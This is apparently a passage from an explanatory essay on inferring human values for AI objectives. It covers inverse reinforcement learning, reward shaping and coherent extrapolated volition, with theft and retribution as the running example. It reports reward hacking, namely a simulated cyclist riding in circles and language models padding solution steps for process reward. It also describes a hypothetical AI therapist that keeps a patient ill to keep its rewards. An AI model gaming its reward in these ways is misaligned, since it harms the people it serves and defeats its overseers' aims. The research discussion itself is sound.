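Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem about slight mixtures only for this example, and they doubt that a reward function learned from real people would be an exact mixture of reward and value. But they expect the problem to arise more widely. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI therapist treats obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then build up to longer periods. An AI that had learned to treat each short success as a reward might keep prompting short successes and never cure the patient, since a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop.

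An agent has to be fairly competent to fail in this way. In the three-state example, an agent choosing at random between staying and moving would average about 0.55 per step, half as good as the right policy but far better than −1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this point about errors in general, not just confusion between means and ends. It gives conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe.

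Designers can also reward progress safely if they do it in the right way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. They proved that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward is a difference in "potential", where the potential can be any score assigned to the states:

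extra reward = potential of the new state − potential of the old state

(If the agent discounts future rewards, the designer multiplies the new state's potential by the discount factor.)

We can try this in the three-state example, using value as the potential. Moving to the means adds 16.76 to the reward, moving on to the end adds another 2.12, and returning to the common state subtracts 18.88, so the changes cancel out over a full round. An agent that stays at the means gets no extra reward and still averages −1, while the right policy still averages 1.12. Learning becomes much easier because each right decision now gives an average reward of 1.12 immediately, so the agent doesn't have to reach the end to find out that it chose correctly.

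Other kinds of extra reward can change the best policy. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to its destination, without an equal penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes similar behaviour in language models that earned 40% of their reward from the share of their solution steps that were correct. They learned to break simple operations into far too many steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) also reports unnecessary steps, and reduces the problem by limiting how much reward a model can accumulate from them.

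Shaping helps designers who already know the true reward function, but the theorem limits what an observer can discover about it, because extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged also leave no trace in the behaviour of someone who follows it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that an observer of behaviour in a single environment can identify the reward function only up to a potential, however much data she has. For example, one woman may be satisfied when the thief pays his fine, and another when the street becomes safer as a result. As long as fines keep making the street safer, the two may fine exactly the same thieves.

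### Behaviour that fits any goal

Most of these results assume that people pursue their goals sensibly, apart from some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without that assumption. In their model, a person's planner is whatever turns her goals into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. The observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation and has to work out which goals and planner produced that behaviour.

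Any set of goals can fit a person's choices if the observer assumes a matching planner, the process that turns goals into actions. Suppose a woman always fines cheats. She may want cheats to lose money and act sensibly to bring that about. She may instead want them to prosper, but have a planner that always picks the action worst suited to her goal. Or she may want nothing and fine cheats regardless. All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly.

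Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner together. Reversing both the goals and the planner turns the sensible explanation into its opposite, and the two are about equally simple because the reversals add little to the program. The explanation that she wants nothing is among the simplest, because it needs little more than a description of what she does.

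A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include facts like that. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this part of their case rather than prove it, and their proofs of the other parts assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

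Watching the woman in more situations wouldn't necessarily help, because the absurd explanations fit her behaviour in all of them. It also wouldn't help with the woman who would keep punishing however often punishment failed to protect her. Everything she does fits either a desire to punish combined with a sound planner, or a desire for safety combined with a planner that relies on a stored value.

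Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people judge one another's goals all the time and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

Their result is less damaging to research on punishment than it may sound. A fairly weak assumption is enough to rule out the idea that people who fine cheats want cheats to prosper, which nobody seriously suggests anyway. We need a stronger assumption to tell whether people want punishment for its own sake or use it as a shortcut to safety. For example, the idea that a shortcut should fade assumes that people who are wrong about how to get what they want will learn from experience.

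### Evidence that would narrow the answer

If we assume that people act fairly sensibly, the most useful further evidence is what they do when circumstances change. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can freely change where each of an agent's actions leads can recover the agent's reward function as completely as is theoretically possible, in only a few experiments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which an observer can recover the reward function as fully by watching several agents who have the same goals but face different circumstances.

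The payoff-removal test is an experiment of this kind, because hiding a fine changes what the fine leads to. But the observer must also allow for people who haven't yet adjusted to the change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that this person's choices will, in the long run, be about as good as the best available, she can work out which action the person prefers in each situation, but generally not how the person ranks the others. She might learn that a victim would rather fine a cheat than let him go, but not whether the victim would rather scold him than let him go.

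Evidence about beliefs matters just as much. Even an observer who knows what a person believes can't work out her rewards from her behaviour in a single environment. With three states and two possible actions in each, there are six rewards to find, but her behaviour supplies only three independent numbers. If her beliefs are unknown too, there is even more to infer from those three numbers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which researchers inferred beliefs by taking the goal as known. Professional tennis players presumably serve to win the game, so the researchers could use where the players aimed to infer how they thought each kind of serve would affect their chances. With punishment, we would have to do the reverse and use what people expect a fine to achieve to infer what they want from it.

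Marklund and Van Roy show that choices between episodes can help separate terminal goals from instrumental ones without separate questions about beliefs. Their program learns a reward function and a value function at the same time. They tested it on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid and stay there. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so the two often preferred different episodes. The program recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to a tenth of the gap between the lowest and highest rewards.

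The program can separate the two functions because only the last state of an episode involves expectations about the future. If two episodes end in the same state, those expectations cancel out, and any preference between the episodes must come from what happened on the way. These comparisons also made learning faster. Goodwin and Benforado had in effect made such a comparison when they asked how much pain a shark should suffer before a death that was coming anyway. For human offenders, a researcher could write two stories that both end with a thief leaving the country for good and nobody knowing what happened to him. In one he has lost the stolen money, and in the other he still has it.

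However, the simulated people chose by exactly the formula that the program assumed, and real people may not. The reader also has to see the two endings as the same. Van Roy notes that people may keep track of a situation differently from the program, which then has to learn how they describe the world as well as what they want from it. A reader who imagines that losing the money humbled the thief before he left the country will think the stories end differently, and may prefer the first because she expects him to steal less abroad.

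A researcher can ask her whether she imagined that, just as interviewers can ask people what they value. But her answer is also behaviour, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument it fits any goal if we allow a strange enough planner. We can infer what she wants from it only if we assume that people mostly know their own motives and report them honestly. There is reason to be careful about assuming that people know their own motives, because the accounts the men in Zurich gave of theirs did not predict their retributive fines.

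## What each test implies for AI objectives built from idealized values

Nobody can tell from a person's choices alone what she values for its own sake, so some writers would base an AI system's goals on what people would want after reflection. The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky asked what designers should have a superintelligent AI do if they knew how to make it do anything they chose.

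### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said but hasn't helped him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B.

The AI would work out everyone's volition from a detailed model of each living person's mind and its own knowledge of the world. It would predict what each person would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. It would then act where these idealized wishes agree. Those wishes could even lead the AI to replace the whole procedure with another, since Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point.

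The diamond example shows that information can correct a belief about means, but Yudkowsky's harder case is about ends. Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes one day to hate nobody, and that the plan would horrify him if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

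This is the reflective endorsement test with an examiner who can see people's motives directly. But Fred is an easy case because he already disapproves of hatred. If he had believed, like Kant, that murderers must die because they deserve it, the AI might have found that he didn't want to be rid of the motive.

Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about AI, has an example closer to retribution. In its article *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, someone wants revenge on the Capulet family but might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Because the talk is about the effects of revenge, a person who wanted the Capulets to suffer for its own sake could agree with all of it and hold back only because feuds do too much harm. If a superintelligent AI could stop feuds from spreading, she would no longer have that reason to hold back.

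Whether an AI would act on people's wish for retribution may depend more on how much agreement the AI needs than on how their values are idealized. Under Yudkowsky's provisional rules, a strong and consistent wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60%, and the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI should leave alone whatever idealized people disagree about. For example, nearly all of them might want it not to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings, so it should not choose the toppings.

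If idealized people disagreed about retribution as thoroughly as philosophers do, the AI would neither punish thieves because they deserve it nor stop human courts from doing so.

Nobody has tried any of this. Arbital calls building an AI's objective from idealized values far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI, and suggests that a project might agree to do it with its second.

### One theft victim, four procedures

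Suppose an AI has to form its objective from the values of one person, the woman whose 20 pence the thief took. She wants to be safe from theft. She also wants the thief to lose 30 pence, and would want this even if he never found out and it made nobody safer. She learned to punish cheats among neighbours who treated her better once she stood up to them. After careful reflection, she still thinks a thief deserves to lose 30 pence and no more.

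The tests suggest four ways to decide which of her motives become the AI's ends. The AI could keep whatever persists without its payoff, or keep what she would endorse. It could drop whatever a debunking argument undermines. Or it could treat her punishing as a means and keep only the ends it served. This is how an AI built in each way would treat three thieves:

| Procedure | Ends in the objective | A fine that would deter others | A fine nobody would learn of | Theft is now impossible, but an old thief went unpunished |
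|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep what persists | Safety; thieves losing money | Fines him | Fines him | Fines him |
| Keep what she endorses | Safety; thieves losing what they deserve | Fines him 30 pence | Fines him 30 pence | Fines him 30 pence |
| Drop what is debunked | Safety; perhaps repayment | Fines him | At most makes him repay | At most makes him repay |
| Keep the ends punishing served | Safety; better treatment | Fines him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

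A designer would see little difference between the four systems while fines still deter thieves. The systems behave differently when punishment protects nobody. In the last case, which resembles Kant's island with its one remaining murderer, two of them would still punish.

Each procedure has its own way of going wrong. The first would keep habits and aversions as well as values, including a dislike of hitting a plastic pipe with a hammer. It also can't tell how far the woman's wish extends. Suppose the AI scores the world in one of these two ways:

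score A = −2 × thefts + 3 × thieves punished

score B = −2 × thefts − 3 × thieves unpunished

Once a theft has happened, punishing the thief is worth 3 points on either score, so the two systems would treat him the same way. But a theft followed by a punishment adds 1 point to score A, so an AI that maximized score A would gain by letting people steal and then punishing them. Score B is highest when nobody steals. People who believe in desert nearly always mean something like score B. To find out which score fits the woman's values, the AI could ask whether she would prefer a world with more thieves, provided they were all punished.

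The result of the second procedure depends on how her reflection happens to go. She might have rejected retribution if she had heard the arguments in another order, or reflection might have created the wish it seemed to reveal. The AI would also have to ask what she endorses for its own sake, or it could mistake a judge who supports deserved punishment only to prevent private revenge for someone who values it in itself.

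Strictly dropping whatever is debunked would have the odder result of removing the woman's belief about what thieves deserve while leaving any spite she has. Greene's argument challenges that belief but not a bare wish to see the thief suffer.

Designers who want to keep only the ends that punishing served must decide how far back to look. In the woman's own history, punishing served safety and better treatment, but in her ancestors' history it served leaving descendants, which she may never have wanted. An AI that aims only at safety might also fine an innocent man whom everybody believes guilty, because his fine would deter thieves just as well, or fine a real thief far more than 30 pence. The woman's belief in desert ruled out both. Designers could add rules against them, but they would then be restoring much of the belief they had removed.

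### The cost of each mistake

Designers can treat a means as an end, so that the AI keeps pursuing something people wanted only for its usual results. They can also remove something people value for its own sake because it looked like a means.

For many motives, wrongly deleting an end is a worse mistake than wrongly keeping a means. Allport's banker first went to sea to earn a living and now longs for the sea. An AI that wrongly treated this longing as an end would waste a few boat trips on him, but if it wrongly dismissed the longing, he would lose something he loves. An AI that deleted parents' love for their children on the grounds that it evolved to spread genes would cause a disaster.

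Punishment differs because its aim is somebody else's loss or pain. If the woman only ever wanted safety, an AI that adopts punishment as an end will hurt thieves for a result nobody wanted. If she does want retribution and the AI leaves it out, she goes without something she values, but nobody suffers pain because of the mistake. Leaving it out is also the better choice at least for a while, because the AI can usually punish a thief later but can't undo pain he has already felt.

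A retributivist may object that this comparison assumes she is wrong. If a situation can be better as a whole when a wrongdoer suffers as he deserves, then letting him off loses something of value besides her satisfaction. But she also thinks it is wrong to make people suffer when they don't deserve it. As long as she has doubts about free will, or about how much anyone deserves, she too has a reason to wait.

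Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, seem to give the opposite advice. They think an AI should err towards changing its values too little when it meets an evolutionary debunking argument, and they count Wiegman's case against retribution among such arguments. They reason that accepting a bad argument could make a safe AI dangerous, whereas accepting a good one won't make a dangerous AI safe. For example, an AI that gave up a prejudice against animals because it came from tribal feelings might go on to stop treating friends and family as important.

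Their reasoning applies poorly to retribution. If an AI is dangerous because it wants wrongdoers to suffer, losing that goal would make it safer. Still, designers can take the advice without letting the AI punish anyone. The AI could keep treating the claim that thieves deserve to suffer as possibly true, but refuse to impose any suffering that protects nobody until people have had much longer to think.

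### Would idealized people still want wrongdoers to suffer?

Optimists expect the wish for retribution to fade as values are idealized, or at least to do little damage. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an online essay from 2026, argues that much of what dictators do comes from the need to stay in power, and that most of them would want a world full of happy people if they were free of that need and much wiser. The essay treats as serious the objection that some would torture their enemies forever. It replies that someone who hates one person has only that person to torture, and that few people would want to create trillions of copies of an enemy.

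This is a reasonable answer to someone who fears the bad would outweigh the good, but it doesn't reassure Bob or anyone who thinks preventing extreme suffering comes first. It also works better for grudges than for principles, because a principle can apply to everyone who breaks it.

One reader brought up religious zealots who want sinners to burn in hell. The essay's author replied that few people whose minds are intact would hold on to important false beliefs, so we might expect most zealots to stop wanting this once they learned that there was no God. The reader answered that hell may have become part of the zealots' picture of a just world, in which case the wish would outlast the belief. Mill's miser similarly came to want money for its own sake.

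In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus doubts that fanatics would even correct their beliefs. He is concerned with s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. He argues that malevolence and ideological fanaticism might survive a long period of reflection, and that some fanatics might see giving up their faith as the greatest possible evil. With a powerful enough AI, they could change the world to fit their faith.

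Thomas Cederborg, who has written about the dangers of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), describes how better information could make people more punitive. In the discussion of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he imagines Jeff, an animal rights activist who says he opposes all suffering and assumes that everyone would agree with him if they knew about factory farms. When Jeff learns that many people would still eat meat after full information and reflection, he decides that they are bad people who deserve punishment. Before that, nobody could have told him apart from Todd, a second character who really does oppose all suffering.

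Jeff isn't cruel by temperament, and neither was Kant. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Managing risks while trying to do good* points out that people who sincerely meant to do good, and largely achieved their aims, have committed many horrors. Removing cruelty from people's idealized wishes would therefore not remove the danger.

Nobody knows how many people would be like Jeff. In a comment on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to the essay about Putin, one person guesses that 1% of people, and perhaps 10% of those who gain great power, have more sadism than empathy. These guesses are about sadism rather than retribution. When another commenter asked how to tell people's real terminal values from their instrumental ones, the answer was "I don't know."

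The nearest thing to evidence about idealized values is what people value now after long reflection. Some philosophers still value retribution after decades of thought, so some idealized people probably would too. But those philosophers mostly defend proportionate punishment of actual wrongdoers. An AI that carried out their wishes would do far less harm than one that carried out the zealots' wishes.

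### Whose morality goes in

Yudkowsky rejected telling the AI to extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred. The judgement that compassion is good and hatred bad also comes from human minds, he argued, so a sound procedure should derive it from them. Designers who adjust the procedure until they like the result are only imposing their own morality, and might as well do so openly.

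To show why programmers shouldn't write their own values into an AI, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligent AI and sincerely want to avoid a mistake. Anyone else would advise them to leave their own values out, and he thinks he should take the same advice. He expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights for the AI to protect, at least three would be wrong.

He saw that if only 20% of people turned out to care about being kind, the rest might let anyone with a computer create conscious minds and torture them. He still would not rule this out in advance. At most, he would let the programmers shut the AI down, or he would appoint a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it.

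But designers can't keep their own morality out entirely, because they have to choose whose wishes count and whether Fred's wish to hate nobody should override his hatred. Yudkowsky admits that the choice of starting point could shape everything that follows.

A later version on Arbital adds a vote, in which the idealized selves of the project's contributors would judge the outcome that everyone's idealized wishes produced. If they rejected it, the AI would start again without any part of a person's thinking that, given unchecked power, would not care about other people's welfare. The argument for this filter is that people who would ignore others if they had the power can't complain when others ignore them. The filter would remove the zealots' wish for hell, but it might spare a retributivist who punishes out of respect for the offender as a person.

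The objection that designers are imposing their morality is much weaker if they leave people's idealized wishes as they are and only limit what the AI will do about them. A designer can refuse to build an AI that punishes people without deciding what anyone deserves.

### Agreement, and how bargaining undoes it

A rule that the AI acts only on broad agreement should stop most retribution, because its opponents could block it. But people agree on little. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote in a survey about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter of people. Even those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as cited sources, expert opinion or a willingness to state unpopular views.

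The answers averaged only 40 words, so someone who didn't mention a value may still hold it. The survey also recorded what first came to mind, which is very different from idealized wishes. But developers use similar data today. They commonly combine people's choices between pairs of answers into a single score, which loses the disagreements and the reasons for the choices.

One way to handle disagreement between people is to let their idealized selves bargain, as rival moral theories do in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model". In the original version, if the members reach no deal, a lottery gives one of them complete control. Cederborg noticed that this rule rewards anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others, and Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 note on Arbital.

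Suppose that 1% of people want to put everybody else in hell, and that for everybody else hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% would all choose heaven, the lottery is worth this much to each of them:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

That is worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand the whole future in return for giving up hell, and the rest would be slightly better off accepting. If hell were only ten times as bad, the lottery would be worth 0.89, and the 1% could still demand about 11% of the future. People who want to inflict worse punishments can therefore demand more from the others in return for not inflicting them. An ordinary retributivist, who wants thieves to lose 30 pence, would gain almost nothing this way.

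The flaw is in what happens when there is no deal. If the AI did nothing in that case, the 1% would have no hell to trade away. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start from the lottery, and that anyone who could miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

### Limits and mixtures

Cederborg proposes that the AI consider a wish about a particular person only if the wish shows concern for that person's welfare, or if that person would approve of the AI considering it. He offers this as an idea to explore and thinks a safe design would need much more.

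The rule would block the zealots. It would also block the woman's wish to fine the thief, unless he agreed that he deserved it, as Michael Moore thought guilty people would. But read literally, the rule goes too far, because the AI would also have to ignore deterrence. A wish to fine a thief so that others are safe isn't concern for the thief either. A version that allowed deterrence would have to distinguish wanting the fine for its results from wanting it for its own sake, so designers would again need the tests.

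*De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* proposes building a restrained AI, with no goals that always favour more of something, whether more happiness or more punished thieves. This would remove most of the danger in score A. Its author concedes that such an AI may be technically hard to build and might lose out to less restrained competitors.

Designers could also spread the decision over several moral views. Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They illustrate the idea with a proposed test, for which they report no results. One copy of the language model GPT-4 would judge acts by total welfare, as a utilitarian does, another by duties, as a deontologist does, and a third by common sense. The copies would receive made-up evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad,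 then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would prevent the killing.

A parliament like this would treat the theft victim's case sensibly, punishing only guilty people and only when it did some good. The utilitarian would vote against a fine that protects nobody, and the deontologist would vote against fining an innocent man. The old thief in the world without theft would go free. However, the design relies on inaction being safe, as Dale and Saad acknowledge, and inaction isn't safe during a robbery.

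### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would not align AI to anyone's preferences, even idealized ones. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that these preferences change with time and context. On this view, the woman's wish to fine the thief is evidence of what she cares about, which might be fairness, safety or respect, rather than an instruction to the AI. The theory that treats people as maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences also can't show which preferences are acceptable.

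They propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. The woman's personal assistant would help her report the theft and get her 20 pence back. It wouldn't secretly take another 30 pence from the thief, even if she still wanted that after long reflection, because a good assistant doesn't do that to other people. An AI that advised judges would follow different norms.

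The paper is a research agenda that covers many topics quickly, and it doesn't claim to have a decisive argument. People who negotiate norms for an AI that advises judges will still disagree about desert, but they may settle on the same rule for different reasons. A retributivist could accept a limit on sentences because nobody deserves more, and a believer in deterrence could accept it because people stop trusting courts that punish too harshly. The limit would then hold whether or not anyone found out who was right about punishment.
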